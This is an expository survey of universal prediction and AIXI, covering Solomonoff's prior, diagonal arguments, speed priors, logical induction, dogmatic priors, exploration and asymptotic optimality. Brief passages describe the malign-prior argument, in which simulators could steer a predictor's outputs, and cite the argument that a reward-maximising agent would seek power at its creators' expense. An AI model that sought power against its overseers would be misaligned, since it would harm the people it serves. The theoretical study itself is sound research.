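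Cole Wyeth originally thought the argument was wrong, reasoning that if a good prior gives high probability to living in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth accepts that Solomonoff's predictor has a flaw that makes the argument more plausible. The predictor doesn't assume that it is part of the universe it predicts, so its data could just as well describe the inside of a star. The intended explanation therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a decision-maker's sensors. Most of those bits are unnecessary if the data come from beings who simulate only decision-makers.

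But the beings' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants would also have to care about influencing other universes. Wyeth adds that moments with a short description become rarer as time passes, so a predictor that experiences no interference should gradually learn not to expect it. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Matolcsi (2024) thinks that the argument doesn't need Solomonoff's predictor and that a more general version can replace it.

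Penalising programs for their running time would reduce the weight of simulated universes. But a commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a strict time limit would usually also exclude an exact simulation of our own universe, which takes too much computation. The predictor would then have to rely on faster approximations, and the true source might no longer be among its hypotheses.

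## Putnam's diagonal argument: limits on computable priors

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable source, but no program can calculate its predictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that every predictor a program can run fails to learn some sequence that a program can print. His proof is a diagonal argument, named after proofs that change every entry on the diagonal of an infinite table.

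### A sequence that defeats Laplace's rule

The construction works for any computable predictor that gives a probability for the next bit. At each step, it runs the predictor on the sequence so far and adds the less probable bit, or a 1 if both have probability one half. The table shows this for Laplace's rule, which assigns probability (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next bit being 1 after *a* ones in *n* bits.

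| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability of that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence alternates forever. The pattern is obvious, but Laplace's rule only counts ones and zeros, so it never gives the actual bit a probability above one half. Over the first 1,000 bits, its logarithmic loss is about 1,005 bits, slightly more than a forecaster would lose by always predicting 50%.

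If we add the missing pattern to the predictor, the construction produces a different sequence that the new predictor can't learn. Suppose a mixture puts half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on an expert that predicts the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The mixture learns that sequence quickly. But it gives a 1 a probability of 75% at the start, so the construction begins with a 0. That eliminates the new expert, and the construction then defeats Laplace's rule much as before, producing 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

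Randomising doesn't help either. Randomised quicksort is safe from an adversary who can't see its random choices, but this construction needs only the approximate probabilities, which a program can calculate. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) shows that a program that calculates each probability to within 1/6 can keep the predictor's expected error at 1/3 or more on every bit of a sequence that another program predicts perfectly.

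The construction also limits computable priors. Each bit has a probability of at most one half, so the first *n* bits together have a probability of at most 2^(−*n*). A prior that gave the whole sequence a probability of one in a million would have to give at least that much to its first 20 bits, but their probability is already below one in a million. Every computable prior therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and no amount of data can raise that probability.

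### Putnam's case against Carnap

Putnam aimed the argument at Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to define by formula how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Sterkenburg says in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be specifying a universal learning machine. Such a machine should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. The diagonal sequence shows that no computable machine can detect every computable pattern.

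Putnam concluded that the project was misguided, because no such formula could do what a reasonably good human judge might. This comparison seems to be the weaker part of the argument, since if human reasoning is computable, some computable sequence defeats each human judge too. But Putnam did prove that anyone who knows a method's program can find a pattern the method will miss.

A mixture of all computable predictors has bounded regret relative to each of them, but it isn't computable, so it lies outside that class. Sterkenburg asks whether some larger class could contain its own universal predictor. The lower semicomputable semimeasures seem to be such a class, since their mixture is one of them. The construction above doesn't work on them because approximating a probability from below can show that it is above one half but never that it is at most one half, so a program can't tell which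 bit to add.

But those approximations are for the probabilities of whole strings. To predict the next bit, Solomonoff's predictor divides one such probability by another, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that the resulting predictions are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below.
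2. It could then search for a number of ones after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half. The search must succeed, because the predictor learns the sequence of all ones.
3. The program prints that many ones and then a 0. It searches again for a number of further ones with the same effect, prints them and another 0, and continues in this way forever.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives every 0 in it a probability below one half. It therefore never converges on the sequence, although it should converge on all computable ones.

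Moving to an even larger class of predictors doesn't help. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal constructions also work for predictors that can use an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves problems no program can solve. At every level of the standard hierarchy of incomputability, a predictor that is universal for its class falls outside that class.

### Levels of incomputability

Leike and Hutter worked out where Solomonoff's predictor belongs in this hierarchy. A program can calculate a computable number to any requested precision, but it can only approximate a lower semicomputable number from below. The program's estimates of a limit computable number also converge, but they may move both up and down. Beyond that level, an ordinary computer can't produce estimates that converge.

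The toy machine from the previous section shows why predictions are harder to approximate than the probabilities of strings. After four zeros, the correct probability of another zero is 17/18. A calculation's estimate starts at 1/2 and later rises if it has so far found only the program that copies coin flips, but starts at 1 and later falls if it has found only the program that prints zeros forever.

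| Version of the predictor | Probabilities of strings | Predictions of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| Rescaled at each step so that 0 and 1 add up to one | limit computable | limit computable |
| Without programs that stop printing | not limit computable | not limit computable |
| Without such programs, and rescaled | not limit computable | not limit computable |

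Removing the programs that stall would make the predictor easier to interpret but harder to compute, since no general test can identify them. Leike and Hutter prove the negative results in the last two rows only for specially built universal machines. They argue that an ideal method should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no real computer can approximate it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) starts from the same classification, because AIXI, an incomputable agent, uses a similar prior.

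### Legg's theorem

A diagonal sequence is about as simple as the predictor it defeats, because its program consists of the predictor's program and a few instructions for reversing the guesses. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* uses this to show that powerful predictors must be complex. Legg's predictors guess bits instead of giving probabilities, and they have unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

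Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. "Always 0" learns any sequence that ends in zeros forever, however complicated its beginning. But a predictor that learns *every* sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. If it were much simpler, its diagonal sequence would have a program shorter than *n* bits, and the predictor would get every bit of it wrong.

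Predictors of roughly this size do exist. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. A predictor with *h* built in can run all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel, wait until *h* of them have printed enough bits, and copy one that agrees with the data. Programs that stop printing eventually fail to print enough bits, and the predictor then copies the right sequence once it has seen enough data. For *n* = 1,000, storing *h* takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

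If *n* is large enough, nobody can prove that any particular program learns to predict every sequence that has a program of up to *n* bits. Suppose a formal system that proves only true statements contained such a proof for *n* = 1,000,000. A short program could search the system's proofs until it found one of this kind, and then print the predictor. The search program needs only the rules of the system and the number one million, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But any such predictor must have a complexity of about a million bits, so the proof can't exist. Legg estimates that for reasonable systems the limit is around *n* = 1,000.

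Legg concludes that at some point work on very general predictors must become mainly experimental. The theorem seems less discouraging in practice, because the sequences that force a predictor to be complex take an extremely long time to compute. Legg also describes a short predictor that learns every sequence that some program can print with the *n*th bit appearing within 2^*n* steps. After seeing *n* bits, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each and predicts the next bit printed by the first one that matches the data. The predictor's diagonal sequence doesn't contradict this, because computing it requires running the predictor, which takes more than 2^*n* steps.

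### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff's prior object that it depends on the choice of universal machine and that it is uncomputable. Defenders have a reply to each objection, but Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the replies conflict.

The reply to the objection about the choice of machine is that the predictions of any two universal priors converge with probability 1. This follows from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, because the two priors agree on which events have probability zero. The reply to the objection about computability is that a program can approximate the prior, for example by stopping its search for short programs after a fixed time.

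However, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. For example, Laplace's rule gives the endless alternating sequence probability zero, while the mixture described earlier gives it one half. After ten alternating bits, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 50% under Laplace's rule and 99.98% under the mixture. As the alternation continues, the probability that it will last forever approaches one under the mixture but stays at zero under Laplace's rule.

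Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart on this kind of polarisation. If one prior allows for something that another rules out, the first must assign some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data. A defender who relies on convergence therefore has a prior that nobody can use, while one who relies on approximation has a usable prior whose predictions may always depend on the choice of machine.

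A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but Neth points out that they would share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. Subjective Bayesians can accept this more easily, because they already regard a prior as expressing someone's assumptions.

A defender could also regard the universal prior as their real opinion and the approximation as a calculating tool, like a rounded value of π. Neth doubts that a person or a machine can have an incomputable prior, since physical agents seem able to represent and act on only computable ones. Sterkenburg adds that anyone who approximates the predictor must decide when to stop calculating. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the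 prior remains unusable. Sterkenburg also notes that every computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff doesn't rule out any computable predictor.

Regret offers a more promising answer, because it doesn't require forecasters to converge. The mixture's logarithmic loss is at most 1 bit higher than that of Laplace's rule on every sequence. After ten alternating bits, the mixture's loss is about 10 bits lower, and the difference keeps growing as the alternation continues. This reason for preferring the mixture doesn't depend on which machine anyone finds natural. But it is only a partial answer, because it favours adding experts to the list without determining which ones to add.

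### Priors that penalise running time

A program has to run the predictor to print its diagonal sequence. A slow predictor can therefore compete with all fast ones, because its diagonal sequence is also slow to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies priors that use this idea. One of them assigns each string the sum of 2^(−ℓ)/*t* over all programs that print it, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and *t* is the number of steps it takes to print the string.

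Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first *n* bits of a sequence within *n*² steps. The prior then gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/*n*², so, by the same reasoning as for Solomonoff's predictor, it makes at most 100 + 2 log₂ *n* mistakes. For the first million bits, the limit is 140 mistakes, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's predictor. For random sources whose probabilities a program can calculate in polynomial time, the expected number of errors beyond those of a forecaster who knows the source grows no faster than √(*n* log *n*).

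Filan and colleagues prove that a program can compute this prior to any fixed relative accuracy in doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^*n*) steps for *n* bits, but not in polynomial time. If polynomial time were enough, a program could also compute the diagonal sequence in polynomial time, and the predictor would be wrong on every bit instead of making a logarithmic number of mistakes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 2002 speed prior in effect uses the weight 2^(−2ℓ)/*t*, which penalises long programs more heavily. Computing it takes at most exponential time in general, and polynomial time when the data follow a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. It also makes only logarithmically many mistakes on such sequences, but Filan and colleagues could not show that it predicts random sources well.

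Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a predictor can run in polynomial time if its designer fixes in advance how long the sources may take to compute. The predictor may then fail on sources that take slightly longer, whereas the speed prior of Filan and colleagues covers sources computable in any polynomial time.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such statements. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms, so a perfectly consistent Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

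Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves more theorems each day, and traders buy and sell shares at the current prices. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition weakens a standard requirement that nobody should be able to construct a set of bets certain to win against rational beliefs.

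*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this condition forces the prices to reflect patterns. If the prices keep failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program can identify, a trader can repeatedly profit from it. For example, if no fast method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" has to approach 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader who kept selling shares would earn about 5 cents per share on average.

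Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices. They prove that in the limit the prices are logically consistent and dominate the universal semimeasure. This is compatible with Putnam's argument because a program can compute the prices for any given day but not their limit.

The diagonal construction has a counterpart in logical induction, a statement that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. The prices of such statements approach 50 cents, and traders can't exploit the remaining error because their orders must change gradually with the price. The main weakness is that the proofs give only poor bounds on how soon any of these properties appear, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

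### A superpredictor for primitive recursive experts

In July 2026, Leshem extended prediction with expert advice to a very large class of experts, the primitive recursive predictors. A program is primitive recursive if it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. Such programs always halt, though some take far longer than exponential time. A single program can also list all of them, which is impossible for the set of all programs that always halt.

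Leshem's superpredictor uses exponential weights, as Hedge does, but adds the experts gradually. Expert number *e* joins after *e*(*e* + 1)/2 rounds with a prior weight of 1/((*e* + 1)(*e* + 2)). On every sequence, the expected number of errors in *N* rounds exceeds that of expert *e* by at most

*e*(*e* + 1)/2 + √*N* × (ln((*e* + 1)(*e* + 2)) + 0.43),

once the expert has joined. For expert 100 and a million rounds, this is about 14,700 errors, or 1.5% of the rounds. But a predictor with a 100-bit description could be number 2^100 on the list, and it would then join only after about 10^60 rounds. The guarantee is therefore of practical use only if good experts come early.

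The superpredictor is computable, but Leshem proves by a diagonal argument that it can't be primitive recursive. If the data come from a computable source whose statistics stay the same over time, the superpredictor's error rate approaches the lowest that any computable predictor can reach. This is because the list includes a predictor based on the compression method PPM, which reaches that rate.

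Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which the error rate of every primitive recursive predictor tends to one half, while that of a version of the superpredictor tends to zero. This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof includes lookup tables of longer and longer beginnings of that sequence in the superpredictor's list of experts.

The method works for any list of predictors that always halt, if a program can generate the list and run every predictor on it. One such list contains every predictor that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves will always halt. Stronger axioms can add predictors to the list, but it will always leave out some computable predictor.

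## AIXI: the universal prior in agents that act

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions to define AIXI, an incomputable agent that considers every environment a program can simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable source on any universal machine, but AIXI has no comparable guarantee, and on some universal machines it does almost as badly as an agent can.

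### Definitions of AIXI and Legg–Hutter intelligence

At each step an agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

*V*(π, ν) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …).

The discount factor γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

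In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and to measure it by

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−*K*(ν)) × *V*(π, ν) over all environments ν,

where *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. AIXI is, by definition, the policy with the highest Legg–Hutter score. This is the average-case criterion with the universal distribution as the prior. AIXI chooses each action in three steps:

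1. Update the weights of the environments by Bayes' rule, using the observations and rewards so far.
2. For each available action, find the plan for all later steps that has the highest value on average under these weights. The plan may depend on future observations.
3. Take the action with the best plan.

Some programs in the mixture stop producing observations. The formula includes no reward after that point, so AIXI values the end of an environment the same as receiving zero reward forever.

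### Beliefs that the agent never tests

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a weather forecaster sees whether it rains regardless of the forecast. Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 10% to the first possibility.

If the agent tries B once and then sticks with the better button, its expected value at γ = 0.9 is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.586. Always pressing A has a value of 0.6, so the agent presses A. Pressing A reveals nothing about B, so the agent faces the same choice with the same probabilities at every later step and never tries B. If B gives a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.4 per step forever. A more patient agent with γ = 0.99 would value the experiment at 0.635 and try B.

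A predictor that gives the true hypothesis a weight of 10% loses at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, over the whole future. The agent's loss has no such limit, even though it reasons correctly from its prior.

### Heaven, hell and policy regret

Some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent's first action determines every reward. In environment 1, action α leads to a reward of 0 at every step and action β to a reward of 1 at every step. These outcomes are usually called hell and heaven. Environment 2 swaps the two actions. The table shows the regret after *m* steps.

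| First action | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α | *m* | 0 |
| β | 0 | *m* |

An agent that picks α with probability *p* has an expected regret of *pm* in environment 1 and (1 − *p*)*m* in environment 2, so its expected regret is at least *m*/2 in one of the two. Over 10,000 steps, that is at least 5,000. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 59.

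The regret in this table differs from Hedge's, which compares the learner with an expert on the outcomes that occurred. For an agent, the comparison has to begin at the first step, because another policy would have produced a different history. Researchers in online learning call this policy regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines it as the highest expected total reward any policy could have earned in the environment, minus the expected total reward of the agent's own policy.

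After a wrong first action, both actions earn 0 at every later step. Ordinary regret is therefore 1, all from the first step, while policy regret is *m*. Similarly, the agent that always defects against a copying opponent has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is about 2 per round.

AIXI has to choose between α and β on its prior alone. If the prior gives environment 1 slightly more weight than environment 2, AIXI chooses β. It then gets no reward from that point on if environment 2 is the true one.

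### The indifference prior

In 2015 Leike and Hutter constructed universal machines on which AIXI behaves badly. The first construction is for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. The modified machine reads *m* extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment.

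The program's bits come from coin tosses, so the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent chooses. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so all of them are optimal and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

The modified machine has no program of *m* bits or fewer, and Leike and Hutter consider it unnatural. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it makes every program of the ordinary machine 1,000 bits longer. It must also be built for a particular lifetime, because an agent that lived longer would again have reasons to prefer some actions.

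### The dogmatic prior

The second construction needs much less bias. It makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy π, such as always pressing the first button, as long as that policy's expected value stays above a threshold. For a threshold of 0.01, seven bits are enough:

1. The modified machine reads the first seven bits of the program. If they are all zeros, it runs the remaining bits on the ordinary machine.
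2. Otherwise it runs the remaining bits in the same way until the agent takes an action that π would not take. From then on, every reward is 0.
3. The ordinary hypotheses together keep a weight of 1/128. Every environment therefore still has a positive weight, and the prior is still universal.
4. While AIXI follows π, the ordinary hypotheses and the punishing ones give the same probability to everything it observes. By Bayes' rule, their weights stay at 1/128 and 127/128.
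5. If AIXI deviates, it earns nothing under the punishing hypotheses and at most 1 under the ordinary ones. Deviating is therefore worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008. Following π is worth the same under both kinds of hypothesis, so AIXI follows π if this is more than 0.01.

Experience gained by following π cannot correct the prior, because only deviating from π would test it. Suppose π predicts bits correctly a third of the time, and each correct prediction earns a reward of 1. AIXI with this prior also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin. When choosing between slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something. But an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds on prediction tasks under any universal prior, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

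One could try to exclude such machines by requiring a short translator between them and some reference machine. Ordinary programs need seven extra bits to run on the modified machine. A translator in the other direction is longer because it has to describe π. Requiring both translators to be short would therefore rule out dogmatic priors for complicated policies, but probably not for a policy as simple as always pressing the first button. Leike and Hutter add that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

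### AIXI's score on another machine

These priors also affect the Legg–Hutter score. The agent that minimises expected reward has the lowest possible score. It is incomputable, but a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to its score by storing its first *k* actions in a table, since discounting makes later rewards unimportant when *k* is large. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this table. AIXI then has the highest possible score when its own machine defines the score, but close to the lowest under the original machine.

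A score can also be chosen to make any given AIXI do badly. The score puts 99% of its weight on an environment where that AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can have nearly the highest score, even one that does nothing.

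Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. Their examples show that no theorem about AIXI's success can hold for all universal machines, so anyone proving such a theorem would have to specify which machines it covers and justify that choice. Each example relies on a machine designed to produce the bad result, so the examples don't show that AIXI would do badly on the machines people normally have in mind.

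### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Before 2015, AIXI also had an optimality result stated without a prior. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means admissible in Wald's sense.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a policy σ were uniformly better than a policy π, the two would have to choose different actions after some history that both could meet. But there is an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and reward 0 forever if it takes any other. π does better than σ in this environment, so σ can't be uniformly better. The environment is computable even if π isn't, since its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

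Admissibility can eliminate some policies when there are only a few environments, as in the first section's payoff table. It eliminates none in the class of all computable environments, so a policy that always takes the same action is admissible, as AIXI is.

### Why prediction has an invariance theorem and action does not

Switching to a machine with a seven-bit translator reduces the weight of each environment by a factor of at most 128. A predictor's loss is logarithmic, so this factor adds at most seven bits of loss over the whole future. An agent's rewards are not logarithmic, so the bound on its score remains a factor of 128. A policy that scores 0.9 on one machine is guaranteed only 0.9/128, or about 0.007, on the other, which is a very weak guarantee when all scores lie between 0 and 1.

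A false hypothesis also stops harming a predictor once the data refute it, but it can harm an agent for its whole lifetime if it concerns an action the agent never takes.

AIXI does keep part of Solomonoff's guarantee. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1, on any universal machine. Leike calls this on-policy convergence. In the example with two buttons, the agent knows exactly what will happen when it presses A, and a dogmatic AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward it gets by obeying.

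### Asymptotic optimality

Leike compares eight criteria for an agent in an unknown environment. Two of them, receiving the maximum reward at every step and following the best policy for the true environment from the start, require knowledge that the agent doesn't have or rewards that the environment may not offer. A further two, Bayes optimality and balanced Pareto optimality, both turn out to be the same as having the highest Legg–Hutter score. That leaves five:

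| Criterion | Requirement | Result in the class of all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | no other policy is better somewhere and at least as good everywhere | every policy meets it |
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | the best average under a universal prior | depends on the machine |
| Probably approximately correct | nearly optimal with high probability after a stated number of steps | probably impossible, since the class is so large |
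| Sublinear regret | policy regret per step shrinks to zero | impossible because of heaven and hell |
| Asymptotic optimality | the agent's value approaches the best value still attainable | possible |

Leike concludes that only asymptotic optimality is both objective and nontrivial. It compares the value of the agent's policy from the present history onwards with the highest value any policy could achieve from there. The strong version requires the gap between these values to shrink to zero with probability 1. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires only that the expected gap shrink to zero. The weak version requires the average gap over all steps so far to shrink to zero with probability 1, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

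AIXI doesn't meet even the weak version, whatever its prior. Laurent Orseau proved this with an environment that offers a safe reward of 1/2 at every step, or a detour that gives no reward and gets longer as time passes. At some point AIXI stops trying the detour, because the reward it would give up exceeds the expected gain. Another environment behaves identically up to that point, but afterwards offers a reward of 1 at the end of the detour. AIXI can't tell the two apart, so it keeps taking 1/2 when it could get nearly 1. Orseau calls this the good-enough effect.

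An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep exploring forever. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this by following AIXI but switching for a time to pure exploration whenever it expects to learn enough. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the number of steps it looks ahead grows slowly enough. Leike proved that Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, is asymptotically optimal in mean. It picks an environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were true, and then picks again. In the two-button example, each pick has a 10% chance of selecting the environment where B gives a reward of 1, so the agent tries B after about ten picks on average.

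Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but Leike's thesis emphasises that the proof covers only deterministic policies. As with quicksort, randomising can give an agent a guarantee that no deterministic agent has.

The exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays 1. If γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and has a regret of 10 after 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500. Unlike the Bayesian agent, it is asymptotically optimal, but few people would choose it for a run of 1,000 steps.

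### Optimal behaviour inside a trap

A trap is a part of an environment that the agent can't leave, such as hell. Asymptotic optimality compares what the agent earns with the most that any policy could earn from the same history. After a wrong first action in the heaven and hell environments, both are 0, so the gap is zero from the second step on. Both first actions are therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, even though the wrong one has the largest possible policy regret.

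Leike and Hutter raise this objection themselves. An agent can meet the criterion by entering a trap where the best policy is easy to find and earns very little. They add that BayesExp must explore even when it knows that doing so will probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. This seems a serious defect in a criterion for agents that can damage themselves or their surroundings, because the requirement to keep exploring makes them more likely to enter traps, and the criterion doesn't penalize them for the reward they lose there.

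The criterion is much more convincing if the environment has no traps. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that switches to the best policy after a long time, whatever mistakes it made before, regains nearly all of the value it would have had. In such environments, with suitable discounting, every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has policy regret per step that shrinks to zero. The converse is false. An agent that chooses the worse of two slot machines at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in a million steps, so its regret per step shrinks to zero, but the gap between its value and the best policy's value never settles at zero.

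Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, study which environments let an agent recover from mistakes quickly enough to reach the best undiscounted long-run average reward. Their main condition is that after any *k* steps, however bad, the agent can return to the optimal level of reward with a total loss of reward that grows more slowly than *k*. For any countable class of such environments, a single policy reaches the highest possible average reward in all of them.

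Even when every mistake is recoverable, slow recovery can repeatedly lower an agent's average reward. Suppose action *a* always earns 1. In one environment, action *b* never earns anything. In others, *b* starts to pay 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. In some of these, *b* starts to pay only if the agent has first taken *a* many times. An agent that has taken *a* 1,000 times has to take *b* 1,001 times in a row to find out whether *b* pays, and it has to repeat such tests forever. If *b* never pays, the tests keep bringing the agent's average reward down to 1/2 or less.

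For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter replace the best average reward with a worst-case version:

*W*(ν) = the lowest, over all finite histories that are possible in ν, of the best average reward still attainable after that history.

If a robot can earn 1 per step with two working arms and at most 0.6 after breaking one, and nothing worse can happen to it, then *W* is 0.6. Under a similar condition on the speed of recovery, a single policy earns at least *W* on average in every environment of a countable class. The criterion requires the agent to make up for temporary losses but not permanent ones. It doesn't reward caution, since a robot that breaks an arm while exploring and then earns 0.6 meets it just as one that keeps both arms does. In heaven and hell *W* is 0, so every policy meets the criterion.

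### Bounded optimality

AIXI also assumes unlimited computing power. Leike proves that no program's estimates converge to AIXI's exact choices, but that for any given margin, some program converges to a policy whose value is within that margin of AIXI's. Hutter had earlier proposed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which searches for proofs that a program of limited length and running time achieves a stated value, then follows the program with the highest proven value.

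Leike shows that AIXI*tl* has a further weakness. On one universal machine, a background program searches for a contradiction in the axioms that the proofs use, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. It never will if the axioms are consistent, so the machine behaves normally. But the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so no proof about any program's value succeeds, and AIXI*tl* has no program to follow.

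In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a criterion with computing limits built in, which ranks programs instead of policies. Given a machine *M* and a class of environments, a program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on *M* has a higher value. The value may be the average under a distribution over the environments or the result in the worst one. This excludes a policy that would need a year of computation for each move, because no program on *M* could carry it out in time.

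The two versions can rank programs differently, as with a mail-sorting machine. One program reads an address in 20 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time, while another takes 50 milliseconds and is right 99% of the time. If the machine has 60 milliseconds to read 95% of the letters and 30 milliseconds to read the rest, the slower program sorts 94% of the letters correctly on average and is better. In the worst case, when the machine has only 30 milliseconds for every letter, the slower program sorts none, so the faster one is better.

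Finding the exact best program for a particular machine is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program meets it if there is some fixed *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well on a machine *k* times as fast as the best program does on the original machine. This ignores constant factors in speed, as theorists do with running times, and it also has worst-case and average-case forms. It makes some design problems easy. For example, if a program's deadline is unknown, one can run it for 1 second, then 2, then 4 and so on, and use the last finished result. The run that produced it always took at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

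Bounded optimality solves the problem of computability, because the best program is by definition one that runs on the given machine. The designer still has to choose the distribution or class of environments and then find a good program, which may take far more computation than running it.

### AIXI in 2025 and 2026

AIXI remains the usual formal model of an ideally intelligent agent. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the Legg–Hutter score to explain what they mean by superintelligence. They place it on the same scale as human-level systems, with AIXI at the upper end. They don't use the score literally, and the choice of reference machine may not matter much for such a rough ordering.

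According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI automatically resolves the conflict between exploring and earning reward, because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its later reward. This is accurate, but the expectation comes from the prior, and a dogmatic prior can stop the agent from exploring at all. They concede that the choice of machine may have practical effects, and suggest that training an approximate version on as much interesting data as possible may be the remedy. This has some theoretical support, since Leike points out that a Bayesian agent may explore too little by itself but can learn enough from the history of a policy that explores well. Records of many different agents would include many deviations from any given policy, and would refute the hypothesis that every deviation leads to hell.

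*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function. One motive is the argument that a reward-maximising agent would seek power whatever rewards its creators chose to give it, even at their expense.

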